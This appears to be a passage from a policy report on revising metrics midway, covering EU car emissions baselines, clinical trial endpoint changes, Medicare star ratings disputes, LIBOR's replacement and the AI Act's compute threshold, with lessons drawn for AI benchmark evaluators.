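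The before-and-after comparison introduced a baseline, which was a new source of error. People often enter training just after their earnings have fallen, and many of them would have seen their earnings recover without any help. If someone who normally earns $1,000 a month enters training in a $600 month, a return to $1,000 looks like a $400 gain from training. Such a baseline can mislead even when nobody manipulates it, but European carmakers had both a reason and a way to influence theirs.

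### One car, two tests

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars. The limit for 2021 was 95 grams per kilometre across all makers, based on a laboratory test designed in the 1970s. By 2017 cars emitted almost 40% more on the road than in this test. The EU introduced a more realistic test that year, and until the end of 2020 new cars approved under it received an emissions figure from both the old test and the new one.

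Meanwhile, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was planning limits for 2025 and 2030. It had too little data from the new test to set them in grams, so it proposed percentage cuts, starting with 15% by 2025, from a baseline that would depend on that test's results. A carmaker could therefore gain from a low result on the old test, which helped it meet the current limit, and a high result on the new one, which would raise the next limit.

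Carmakers could raise the new result without changing the car. The rules distinguished the value measured in the test from the value the maker declared in the car's papers. The declared value couldn't be lower than the measured one, but it had no upper limit.

In July 2018 the Commission said that carmakers were inflating their test results. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, had examined 114 sets of test data and found that declared values were on average 4.5% above measured ones, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, a report from BVRLA, a British trade body for vehicle rental and leasing. *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reported that the difference reached 13% for some models. Under the old test, declared values had typically been about 4% below measured ones, according to BVRLA.

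We would expect that reversal if makers declared whatever suited them. The new rule against declaring less than the measured value would have removed the old 4% reduction anyway, but it can't explain why makers declared 4.5% more than the rule required.

The Commission also had some evidence that makers prepared cars differently for the two tests. Auto Express' *Car makers may already be manipulating new emissions tests* describes cars that began the new test with drained batteries, so the engine burned extra fuel to charge them, and cars with the stop-start system, which stops the engine at a standstill, switched off. This would raise the measured value itself. Transport & Environment, an environmental campaign group, reports in *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018) that the Commission put the effect at about 5%. The group considered over-declaring legal at the time, but thought that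 switching off the stop-start system was almost certainly illegal.

### The industry's denial

Carmakers rejected the accusation. The German industry association said "reporting higher emissions would be counterproductive". Volkswagen said independent institutions carried out the tests under neutral supervision, and that it could rule out any artificial increase in its measured values. As Müller quotes it, this statement doesn't address the gap between measured and declared values. The French carmaker PSA said there was "no cheating" at the group.

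The association had a reasonable argument. Many countries tax cars by their official emissions, so a maker that inflates its figures makes its own cars more expensive to own, while the softer common target also helps its rivals. A company with a tenth of the market that inflated its results by 5% would raise a market-wide baseline by only about 0.5%. Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* accepted this reasoning and concluded that makers must have colluded.

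Even without collusion, the rules for 2021 to 2024 gave each company its own reason to over-declare. To convert the old limit to the new test, the EU multiplied each maker's old target by the ratio of its declared new-test average to its old-test average in 2020. For example, if a maker had a target of 95 g/km and its cars averaged 95 on the old test and 110 measured on the new one, declaring 110 would give it a new target of 110. Declaring 115.5 instead would raise the target to 115.5, leaving 5.5 g/km of room once the maker could declare lower values for similar cars. The maker that over-declared got the entire benefit, which lasted four years.

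### How an inflated baseline shrinks a cut

Transport & Environment calculated how much the inflation could weaken the 2025 target. If a car truly emits 100 g/km, inflating its test result by 5% gives 105. Declaring a value 4.5% higher than that brings the official figure to about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5, which is only 6.5% below the car's true emissions, less than half the intended cut.

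In general, if *i* is the inflation of the baseline and *c* is the required cut, both as fractions, the real cut is:

c − i(1 − c)

The formula shows that inflation matters less when the required cut is larger. The table compares the originally proposed cuts for 2025 and 2030 (15% and 30%) with the later targets for 2030 and 2035 (55% and 100%).

| Required cut | Real cut with 4.5% inflation | Real cut with 10% inflation |
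|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 26.9% | 23.0% |
| 55% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Inflating the baseline by 17.6% would cancel a required 15% cut (0.15/0.85), but a target of zero stays the same however much the baseline is inflated. An AI evaluator that asks for a 15% reduction in harmful answers therefore needs a much more reliable baseline than one that asks for a 90% reduction. An evaluator that knows enough about the test to choose a number can avoid the problem by stating the target directly, such as no more than two harmful answers per thousand.

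The campaign group's arithmetic is correct, but it describes close to a worst case because it assumes that all the inflation is gone by 2025. Inflation helps a maker only to the extent that the maker can later stop inflating. If makers still overstated their emissions by 5% that year, meeting a target of 93.5 would require true emissions of about 89, a real cut of 11%. The 5% effect of test preparation was an estimate from early data, and the Commission claimed only "some evidence" of the practice.

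### Repairing the baseline before anyone measured it

The European Commission responded in December 2018 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042* (2018), which required van makers to report measured as well as declared values for vehicles registered in 2020. A parallel rule covered cars. *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019), adopted the following April, based the targets for 2025 onwards on the measured values.

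The timing helped a great deal because the Commission found the problem in the first year of the new test and fixed it about a year before the 2020 registrations that would determine the baseline. It didn't have to re-score any carmaker, and carmakers knew before 2020 began that declaring higher emissions would no longer soften the 2025 target. If the Commission had found the inflation only in 2022, it would have needed measured values that it might never have collected.

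Using measured values doesn't stop a maker from testing a car with a drained battery. In the campaign group's example, using measured values would lower the baseline from 110 to 105, and a 15% cut from that baseline would be a real cut of about 11%. The Commission also wanted makers to prepare cars in the same way for both tests. The ICCT, a research organisation that studies transport emissions, says in *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values* that the December 2018 revision and the new standards aimed to close the loopholes that let makers raise the ratio between the two tests' results.

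The final figures come from the Joint Research Centre report *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (2023), in which Suarez, Komnos and colleagues calculated a baseline of 110.1 g/km for cars. A 15% cut gives a 2025 target of 93.6 g/km.

These numbers look almost the same as those in the campaign group's example, where an inflated baseline of 110 led to a target of 93.5. The resemblance is a coincidence. In the example, 110 is a false reading for a car that truly emits 100. The official 110.1 is the old limit of 95 g/km converted to the new test, which gives higher results for the same car because it is longer and more demanding. For each maker, the conversion is:

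95 × (average measured on the new test in 2020) / (average on the old test in 2020)

Across the whole market the ratio was about 1.157, and 95 × 1.157 is about 109.9. The official figure is slightly higher, at 110.1, because it weights makers by their 2021 registrations. It is therefore no evidence that anyone inflated anything. It also isn't a measure of what cars emitted. The average new car in the 2020 data measured 123.4 g/km on the new test.

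With declared values, the ratio would have been 1.211, the baseline about 115 g/km and the 2025 target nearly 98 g/km, so the repair made the target roughly 4 g/km stricter.

The formula also gave makers no reason to hold back cleaner cars in 2020 to protect their later targets. If a maker sold cars that were 10% cleaner on both tests, the ratio stayed the same and so did the baseline. Makers would have had a reason to wait if the baseline had been their actual emissions. An AI evaluator gets the same protection if it converts the old pass mark to the new grader instead of setting a new pass mark from that year's scores. As with METR's time horizons, conversion works poorly if the effect of the change varies widely between systems. The EU reduced that problem by calculating a separate ratio for each maker.

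### What over-declaration in 2020 can show

The measured values also made it possible to check the suspicion across almost the whole market, whereas earlier evidence came from small samples. Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles*, studied 166 families of similar vehicles from the new test's first year. Makers had over-declared emissions by less than 5% for about 70% of the families, by 5–10% for about a quarter, and by more than 10% for 4%.

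For 2020, Suarez and colleagues had usable data on 11.4 million cars. Among those that weren't fully electric, declared values exceeded measured ones by 4.8% on average. The gap was below 2% for Hyundai and Kia, but averaged more than 6% for Seat and Ford's main European company. For some cars from Fiat, Seat and Jaguar Land Rover, it was more than 15%.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. Authorities later test cars from the production line, and a car can fail if it emits more than its declared value. Because cars vary, a cautious maker leaves a margin. The new test also required a margin of at least 1% when a maker relied on a single measurement. But Hyundai and Kia managed with less than 2%, which suggests that most makers didn't need 6%.

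The average over-declaration didn't fall after the repair. It was 4.5% in the 114 early data sets and 4.8% across the market in 2020, when over-declaring could no longer weaken the 2025 target. One possible reason is that most of the over-declaration had always been a safety margin. Another is that over-declaring still raised each maker's own targets for 2021 to 2024, which the EU continued to base on declared values. The two samples also cover different cars. A clear drop in 2021, when a high declared value no longer helped, would have been evidence of gaming, but 2020 was the only year in which makers had to report measured values for every car, so there is no equivalent figure for 2021.

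An industry-wide agreement on a common margin looks unlikely, given the differences between makers. A looser understanding is still possible, and a maker that could meet its targets without help would have had little reason to over-declare anyway.

So the car case provides good evidence of an opportunity and a motive for gaming, but weaker evidence of how much gaming occurred. That was enough to justify the repair, which placed almost no burden on honest makers because they had already measured the values they now had to report.

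### A change to the compliance period

The 2025 limit took effect on 1 January 2025. On 17 June, almost halfway through the first year, the EU amended the regulation to change how it would judge compliance. A carmaker now has to meet its target on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027, weighted by the number of cars registered in each year, instead of meeting it every year.

The amendment changed the rule for combining results and left the tests, the baseline and the 15% cut alone, but its effect could still be large. For example, a carmaker with a target of 93.6 g/km and equal sales each year might average 100 in 2025, 94 in 2026 and 86.8 in 2027. Under the yearly rule, it would miss the target in the first two years and owe a penalty for each. It would comply under the new rule because its average over the three years is exactly 93.6 g/km.

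The amendment gave carmakers that were behind in early 2025 two and a half years to catch up. It did little for those that had spent money to meet the limit on time, and may have hurt them. Carmakers can form a pool and meet their targets jointly, so one that is above its target can pay one that is well below to pool with it. The amendment made such deals less urgent and let carmakers form pools for 2025 or 2026 as late as the end of 2027.

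Unlike the repair of the baseline, this change didn't correct a fault in the measurement. It applied to cars already sold, but it only made compliance easier, so no carmaker could complain of failing a rule that hadn't existed at the time. Carmakers that had complied early could still complain that they would have acted differently if they had known about the change. An AI evaluator would give developers the same complaint if it extended a safety deadline after some careful ones had delayed a release to meet it.

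Relaxing a rule once can also affect how people respond to the next one. Transport & Environment (2026) describes a further proposal to average results over 2030 to 2032 and lower the 2035 emissions cut from 100% to 90%. A carmaker that expects such changes has less reason to invest early, even if the law still requires it. The group opposes the proposal, and its forecasts of lost electric car sales depend on its own model.

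### Managers whose targets rose after good years

Training centres and carmakers tried to influence how their results were measured or recorded. The ratchet effect would instead lower the results themselves. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer looked for this effect in a survey of managers covering 2011 to 2019. They found that firms raised targets after good results, but found no ratchet effect among the managers.

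The two findings are compatible because the first concerns what firms do and the second how managers respond. A test has to separate the two, and data on targets and results can easily appear to show a response that isn't there. For example, a manager might beat a target of 100 by ten points, get a new target of 105, and then score 104. If six of her original 110 points were luck, her effort hasn't changed, though the lower score may make it look as if she has learned to hold back. The researchers doubt earlier tests because of this kind of problem.

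Convincing evidence would have to show that managers put in less effort because they expected a good result to raise their future targets. One test is to compare similar managers whose targets follow past results to different degrees. If Weitzman's model is right, managers whose targets follow their results more closely should work noticeably less hard. Managers should also hold back less when they expect to leave the job soon, since someone else will then face the harder target.

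Managers might not hold back, for several plausible reasons. Good results can lead to promotion or a better job elsewhere, and a superior who works with a manager every day may notice deliberate underperformance. A firm can also raise a target after a good year and still leave it within easy reach, so the manager loses little. Competition gives AI developers a similar reason to do well, but an outside evaluator is less likely to notice underperformance because it sees much less of a developer's work than a superior sees of a manager's.

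A survey can also miss the effect. Managers may not admit to holding back. In addition, firms choose how closely targets follow results. If firms tie targets closely to results mostly where this causes little harm, their managers will show little reaction. An evaluator that imposed the same rule on every developer might see a stronger reaction.

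## Rules for midway changes in trials, health ratings and financial benchmarks

The US Department of Labor and the European Commission each devised a fix after a fault appeared in their metrics. Medical researchers, the officials who rate US health plans, and financial regulators have general rules for changing a measure already in use. These rules mostly specify who may decide on a change, how much notice people get, and what the decision-makers must publish.

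### Changing the endpoint of a clinical trial

Researchers judge a treatment by its effect on an endpoint, an outcome such as survival or time to recovery. They choose the most important one, the primary endpoint, before the trial starts. Later they may have a good reason to change it, for example if another trial answers the original question or someone finds a better way to measure the disease. *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed* (Evans, 2007) accepts such changes if the decision doesn't depend on the trial's own results.

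Evans would ask where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed interim results, and who is making the decision. He considers the last question the most important. A trial's monitoring board may be a poor choice because it has often seen interim results. Even combined results for all patients can reveal a lot about each group. If 90% of patients across two equal groups have recovered, at least 80% must have recovered in each. Doctors in the trial may also have formed an impression from their own patients without seeing any analysis. Evans therefore suggests asking an outside committee that has seen none of the trial's data.

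Sticking to the original endpoint can have serious drawbacks. In the Physicians' Health Study, which tested aspirin, the monitoring board recommended stopping because the drug seemed unlikely to reduce total deaths, the primary endpoint. The data did show fewer heart attacks, but according to Evans, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't approve aspirin for preventing them, because the researchers hadn't made heart attacks the primary endpoint in advance.

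Evans also warns about vague endpoints. "CD4 count", a count of certain immune cells, could mean the count after 24 weeks, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells. Researchers who haven't specified which they mean can try all four and report the best result. Similarly, an AI evaluator who promises to rank models by "accuracy" without stating how many attempts each model gets can choose the number after seeing the results, without announcing a revision.

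### Two trials that changed course

Look AHEAD tested whether an intensive lifestyle programme prevents cardiovascular disease in overweight people with type 2 diabetes. The trial was meant to have a 90% chance of detecting an 18% fall in cardiovascular events, and its designers expected 3.125% of the comparison group to have an event each year (Brancati, Mary Evans and colleagues, 2012, *Midcourse correction to a clinical trial when the event rate is underestimated*).

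After two years, the monitoring board reported that the event rate in the comparison group was lower than expected. A trial with too few events can miss a real effect. By the usual formula for a two-sided 5% test, a 90% chance of detecting an 18% fall in the rate requires about 1,070 events, and with half as many the chance drops to about 63%. A working group whose members didn't know how the two groups compared considered what to do. The original endpoint covered cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. The trial then added hospital admission for angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart), as *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events* describes.

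The trial's own data prompted this change, so the change fails a strict reading of Evans's first question. But the event rate in the comparison group doesn't by itself show whether the programme works. Even with the new endpoint, the trial didn't succeed. *The Look AHEAD Trial* (Pi-Sunyer, 2014) reports that it stopped after a median follow-up of 9.6 years because it had found no effect on cardiovascular outcomes and was unlikely to find one. The protocol, *Action for Health in Diabetes* (Look AHEAD, 2012), lists the dates of ten revisions over 11 years, which makes it easier to check which rules applied when.

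ACTT-1, a trial of remdesivir for Covid-19, changed its endpoint much faster. It began recruiting in February 2020 and at first judged patients by their condition on day 15. In early April, outside evidence suggested that the illness could last longer than expected, so the researchers replaced the primary endpoint with time to recovery and kept the old one as a secondary endpoint. The monitoring board reviewed the drug's efficacy only after the change. The researchers could switch without restarting the trial because they were already following patients for 29 days.

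### The false positives from a late choice

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. If researchers look at two unrelated outcomes and report whichever looks better, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is:

1 − 0.975² = 4.9%

Chance tends to move related outcomes in the same direction, which reduces the problem slightly. If two outcomes have a correlation of 0.7, the chance that at least one passes a 2.5% test by luck is about 4.2%. An evaluator who tries five unrelated versions of a metric and keeps the one that shows the desired result has a 12% chance of finding it by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the versions, so two versions would each have to pass a 1.25% test.

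Changing a trial's endpoint can cause false positives even when the reason for the change comes from outside the trial. Researchers often check results at several planned points and stop early if the treatment seems to work. If they stop because the old outcome looked unusually good, part of that result was probably luck, and the same luck probably affects a correlated new outcome in the same patients. Checking the new outcome repeatedly adds more chances of a false positive.

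*Group-Sequential Designs With an Externally-Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the extra false positives that can result from changing a trial's main outcome midway by requiring stronger evidence on the new outcome. The method estimates the correlation between the two outcomes, considers every possible effect of the treatment on the old one, and sets the threshold for evidence high enough for the worst case. In simulations, the ordinary test gave up to 6.0% false positives instead of the intended 2.5%, while the corrected test gave at most 2.7%.

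One of their simulated trials had a test statistic of about 2.24 on the new endpoint at its third check, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the researchers had changed the endpoint after the trial had stopped, the corrected threshold would be 2.09, and the treatment would pass. If they had changed it after the first check, the threshold would be 2.37, and the trial would have to continue. The treatment passed at the fourth check.

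A trial may stop early because of the old outcome, with too few patients to judge the new one, and the correction can't make up for the missing data. In one such scenario, the chance of detecting a real effect fell from the planned 90% to 76%. The method also doesn't protect against researchers who see the results for both outcomes and then choose the one that looks better, because Yarahmadi and colleagues assume that the trial's data played no part in the decision to change outcomes.

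### How often researchers disclose the change

Many researchers who change a trial's primary endpoint don't disclose the change in their articles. Among 755 completed phase 3 cancer trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov up to February 2020, 145 (19%) had changed their primary endpoint. The published articles for 102 of those 145 trials (70%) didn't mention the change. Most changes came after the trial's reported completion date, when the people making the decision may already have had access to the results.

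Trials with a changed endpoint were also more likely to report a positive result, with an odds ratio of 1.86 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.82). If half of the trials that kept their endpoint were positive, an odds ratio of 1.86 would mean that 65% of those that changed it were positive. This association doesn't prove that the changes produced the positive results. Some researchers may have picked a more flattering endpoint, but well-funded teams might also be more likely both to update their plans and to test promising drugs.

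The true share of changed endpoints may be higher than 19%. The share was 32% where several versions of a trial's protocol were available, compared with about 16% where there was one version or none. Trials that change more may also publish more versions, which would explain part of the gap. Earlier comparisons that Evans cites found changed, added or missing primary endpoints in 62% of 102 Danish trials and differences in 40% of 48 Canadian ones. Public registration evidently doesn't guarantee disclosure, but it lets outsiders find changes that an article omits.

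### Masking an AI evaluator

Masking would stop an AI evaluator from choosing a revision because it makes a favoured system win. The delay in releasing results could be fairly short, since ACTT-1 changed its endpoint within about two months of starting recruitment. But an AI leaderboard posts results continuously, so by the time a fault appears, everyone may already know which systems each fix would help.

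The evaluator could still give outside reviewers the tasks, the published rules and a sample of attempts, without the models' names or scores. With only a few leading developers, reviewers might recognise a model from its writing style or remember which company had complained about a task. Hiding names and scores would probably work better for judging whether a test follows its instructions than for choosing new weights, because anyone who has seen the leaderboard can guess who benefits from a change in weights.

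AI tests also differ from trials because developers can train their models on the benchmark, and masking the people who revise it doesn't prevent this. Evans describes an alternative for very large trials that may help a little. Researchers use the first stage to choose an endpoint and then test it only on data from the second stage. An AI evaluator could similarly use current models to design a revision and apply it only to later models, with new tasks.

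### How Medicare changes a health-plan measure

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Private companies run its Medicare Advantage plans. Every October the federal agency CMS rates each plan out of five stars, based on measures such as how many patients return to hospital within 30 days. Plans generally need four stars to earn bonus payments.

The federal regulation 42 CFR 422.164 governs changes to these measures. The table follows the text in force on 16 July 2026, in eCFR's *Adding, updating, and removing measures*. The display page is a public web page where CMS shows a measure's results without counting them towards the star ratings.

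| Change | Procedure | Wait before it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Minor update | CMS announces it through the yearly payment notice | None required |
| Substantive update | CMS asks for comments through the yearly notice, then makes a formal rule | At least two years on the display page |
| New measure | CMS asks for comments before the measurement period, then makes a formal rule | At least two years on the display page |
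| Removal because medical guidelines changed, the measure is unreliable or its outside author retired it | CMS announces it before the measurement period | None required |
| Removal for another reason | CMS makes a formal rule before the measurement period | None required |

Minor updates include clearer instructions, extra sources of data, and new medical codes that leave the target population unchanged. The regulation also counts narrowing the population that a measure covers as a minor change. That seems too lenient, because the choice of cases can change who passes. In the worked example at the start, dropping ten faulty tasks reversed the ranking of two AI systems.

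While the updated version of a substantively changed measure is on display for two years, CMS may keep counting the old version. It did this with three measures of whether patients take their medicines when it began adjusting the results for patients' social circumstances. According to PQA, the organisation responsible for the measures, CMS planned to keep counting the old versions while it displayed the adjusted ones, and then to switch. When CMS calculates how much each plan has improved since the previous year, it also leaves out any measure that has changed substantively in between.

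Running both versions protects plans from a sudden change of target and gives CMS time to find faults before the new version affects payments. It also prevents CMS from rushing through a substantive revision to favour a particular plan. However, a display period may miss gaming that starts only once a measure affects payments, and plans can still game the old measure during that period.

Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage* describes a depression screening measure that will cover care given in 2027 and count in the 2029 ratings. Each year's ratings determine the following year's payments, so what a plan does in 2027 will affect its income three years later, in 2030.

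Two years would be too long for many AI benchmarks. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. A few weeks of parallel scoring might be more realistic. An evaluator would also have to display the scores without the tasks, because a developer that sees the test questions can train on the answers. A health plan that knows CMS counts depression screenings, by contrast, can improve its score by screening more patients, which is what CMS wants.

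### The 2024 rulings on recalculated ratings

CMS converts a plan's raw score on each measure into stars using cut points, which it calculates from all plans' scores. To make the cut points more predictable, it adopted a rule in 2019 that they could move by no more than five percentage points a year for most measures scored from 0 to 100. In 2020 it decided to remove extreme outliers before calculating the cut points, starting with the 2024 ratings.

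Most of the outliers were very low scores, so removing them raised some cut points by much more than five points. CMS recalculated the previous year's cut points as if it had removed the outliers then too, and applied the cap to the recalculated figures. Suppose last year's published cut point was 80 but would have been 87 without outliers, and this year's is 89 before the cap. A five-point cap on increases from the published figure would limit the new cut point to 85. CMS's method allows up to 92, so the cut point stays at 89 and a plan scoring 86 loses a star on that measure.

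SCAN, a non-profit insurer, held 4.5 stars from 2018 to 2023 and then fell to 3.5. It calculated that the published cut points would have given it four stars and made it eligible for about $250 million. In *SCAN Health Plan v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2024), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with SCAN that CMS had broken its own regulation. SCAN didn't dispute that CMS could remove outliers or suspend the cap for a year. But CMS had announced the hypothetical cut points only in the explanatory text published with its rule, not in the regulation itself.

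The government argued that any error was harmless because SCAN had known about the plan since 2020 and could have commented on it. Nichols rejected this because the lower rating would cost SCAN millions of dollars. The long notice therefore didn't excuse a revision that contradicted the published rule. CMS could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence to the regulation. An AI evaluator takes a similar risk if it announces a change in a blog post without updating the benchmark's official rules.

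The court's order set aside SCAN's rating and barred CMS from using it to decide on bonuses. Four days later, in a similar case, *Elevance Health, Inc. v. Becerra* (2024), another judge of the same court ordered CMS to recalculate the rating of one of Elevance's plans. He left CMS free to decide whether other insurers should get similar relief, as Becker's reports in *Elevance Health gets partial victory in star ratings lawsuit*.

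On 13 June 2024, CMS told insurers that it would recalculate every plan's rating. According to Coral Health Advisors' *Health Care Matters* (2024), CMS used the published 2023 cut points, let each plan keep the better of its two ratings, and gave insurers until 28 June to revise their bids for 2025. This protected plans that had relied on a rating, but it also made the ratings more generous. For example, if recalculation would raise 20 plans above four stars and drop ten below, applying it to every plan would increase the number of plans with bonuses by ten. Letting each plan keep its better rating would increase it by 20. The ratings also become harder to compare because they come from two different methods.

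### A larger dispute in 2026

On 27 May 2026, a federal judge in Georgia ruled that CMS had unlawfully included 20 measures in the rating of another insurer, Clover. Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars A Federal Court Again Upends CMS's Medicare Advantage Ratings* reports that ten went beyond what the law allowed and that CMS had adopted ten without the required notice and public comment. The judge applied the notice requirement even to the yearly technical notes, as Crowell & Moring's *Clover Insurance v. HHS* explains. Clover's largest contract rose from 3.5 to 4.5 stars, according to Becker's *Clover gets upgrade to 2026 Medicare Advantage star ratings*. CMS appealed in July.

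The Department of Health and Human Services (2026) told the court that Clover chose which measures to challenge based on how well it performed on them. Insurers have little reason to sue over a fault that raises their own rating, so corrections that come from lawsuits tend to push ratings up, even when every fault is real. AI evaluators face the same bias if they investigate only the tasks that developers complain about.

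In June, CMS voluntarily recalculated other insurers' ratings for the 2027 bonuses. Healthcare Dive reported that CMS used the new ratings only where they were higher. Elevance Health complains in its *Plaintiffs Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that CMS dropped 18 measures for the other insurers, keeping some that the judge had found unlawful for Clover and removing some that weren't in dispute.

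Plans were still treated differently in the ratings published that October. Clover's main plans got five stars without the 20 measures, and Clover said they would have got 4.5 with them, according to Asianet Newsable's *HUM Stock Soars, ALHC Sinks As CMS Star Ratings Redraw 2028 Bonuses*. In November, UnitedHealth asked a Georgia court to cancel dozens of its ratings, as Ferrarin (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth Joins Wave Of Medicare Advantage Rating Suits*.

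CMS was also changing the system through formal rules. In April 2026 it cut almost a dozen measures and returned to an older bonus method, which will pay insurers over $18 billion more in the next decade, according to Pifer Parduhn's *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul* (2026). On 20 November it proposed cutting the ratings to 15 measures. McDermott Will & Schulte's *A Tale Of Two Quality Programs* (2026) describes a further proposal to use a different rating system in 12 states from 2029 to 2038. If CMS chose those states at random, comparing them with the others could show how plans respond to a new metric. No such comparison was possible in the job training programme because its measures changed everywhere.

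The courts give health plans a protection that AI developers usually lack, but they take months to act, and their rulings may cover only the company that sued. A leaderboard operator could offer all developers a faster appeal. It would need to set cut points carefully, because CMS can base them on many plans' scores, but on a benchmark with five leading developers, one developer's scores could be enough to move a cut point.

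### Reasons, consultation and transition in finance

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an interest rate, that people use to calculate payments. LIBOR, once the most important benchmark, averaged banks' estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from one another. Some banks skewed their estimates to help their traders or to look financially stronger, and regulators fined several of them from 2012 onwards. In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of securities regulators, published its Principles for Financial Benchmarks.

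Under these principles, an administrator (the organisation that runs a benchmark) should define in advance what counts as a material change to the benchmark's method. When it proposes one, it should give its reasons, specify exactly what will change and when, and give users enough time to work out the effects and comment. Afterwards it should publish a summary of the comments and its response, except where a commenter asks for confidentiality. The procedure should be proportionate to how widely people use the benchmark, and the principles set no fixed notice period.

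IOSCO also asks administrators to have written procedures for withdrawing a benchmark that no longer represents its market, and to encourage users to include a fallback in their contracts. Administrators can also consider running the old and new benchmarks side by side.

In March 2021 the UK regulator announced that the main dollar LIBOR rates would end after June 2023. Many contracts then moved to SOFR, a rate calculated from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt, plus a fixed adjustment. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the adjustment was about 0.26 percentage points, the median difference between the two rates over five years. A borrower who had paid LIBOR plus 2% would pay SOFR plus 2.26%. The adjustment had the same purpose as raising an AI test's pass mark when a new grader is more generous.

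Using a five-year median also made the adjustment hard to manipulate. Five years contain about 1,250 trading days, so someone who distorted 20 of them could move the result only from the 50th percentile of the daily differences to about the 52nd. A baseline from a single year or a single test is easier to manipulate because it uses much less data.

Publishing reasons and comments makes it harder for an administrator to change a method quietly for a favoured customer, but consultation takes months and the transition sometimes takes years. Consultation may work better for interest rates than for AI benchmarks because lenders gain and borrowers lose when a rate rises, so both sides have reason to respond. An AI evaluator would hear mostly from a few developers and seldom from buyers or the public. Consulting on individual tasks could also reveal the test, so consulting on the design and the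 scoring rule would be safer.

### The AI Act's adjustable threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold, but using 17 trillion tokens would put it just above.

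The Act lets the European Commission amend this number when technical progress makes it necessary. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act, which changes the threshold without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. This is quick compared with passing a law, but leading AI developers may release several models in that time.

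Technical progress can justify either a lower or a higher threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. If the number needed halved each year, a model that required 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 would require a quarter of that in 2026, and a fixed threshold would miss it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those improve, a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations may fall well behind, which would justify a higher threshold.

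A developer might plan its training to finish just below the threshold. This strategy is less reliable because the Commission can amend the threshold, or designate a model below the threshold that it judges capable enough. But the Commission depends partly on what a few leading companies disclose about their methods, so those companies may have some influence over where it sets the threshold.

Medicare requires a display period for a substantive change to a measure, but the AI Act doesn't require one for a new threshold on the number of calculations used in training. Lowering the threshold could therefore bring in models that had already been trained. Their developers could no longer reduce the number of calculations and would need time to meet the extra duties. Leaks matter less than they do for a benchmark, because knowing the threshold doesn't give a developer any answers. However, the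 number of calculations only roughly indicates what a model can do, because it measures what went into the model.

### Oversight that revises its own metrics

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco want regular revision to be part of AI oversight from the start. In their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, they argue that replacing each failed benchmark with a better one treats every failure as a separate technical fault. They would prefer an institution whose main job is to check whether metrics still measure what they are supposed to. When a metric fails, the institution's staff would also ask why anyone had considered it adequate.

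The essay lists warning signs for this institution to watch: a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, scores that rise without better results in real use, and evidence that test material has entered training data. The first two are ambiguous because they also appear when models have improved. The third is more informative, but the evaluator needs good data from real use to detect it. The essay cites a March 2026 NIST report, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release remains underdeveloped.

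Gasser and his co-authors also favour several separate metrics over a single combined score, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on another. For a hiring system, they suggest measuring accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability across different sets of applicants. This makes it harder to game one measure at the expense of the others. A regulator must still judge whether a system that does well on two of the three may go on sale.

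Under the FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan for medical devices that use AI, a company describes in advance how it may modify a device, how it will validate each modification, and how it will assess the effect. This saves time later because the company and the regulator have already agreed on the procedure. But the plan mainly covers changes to the product. An equivalent for metrics would commit the evaluator to a procedure for changing its own tests, which the evaluator might find harder to accept.

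Permanent monitoring could catch gradual gaming and leaked tests earlier than a review every two years. But its staff would see results all the time, so by Evans's standard they shouldn't choose the replacement metric. One team could decide whether a metric had failed, and a second team without access to the scores could design the replacement. The first team could still influence the result by choosing which metrics to investigate, so it would have to investigate metrics that favour one developer as often as those that favour another.
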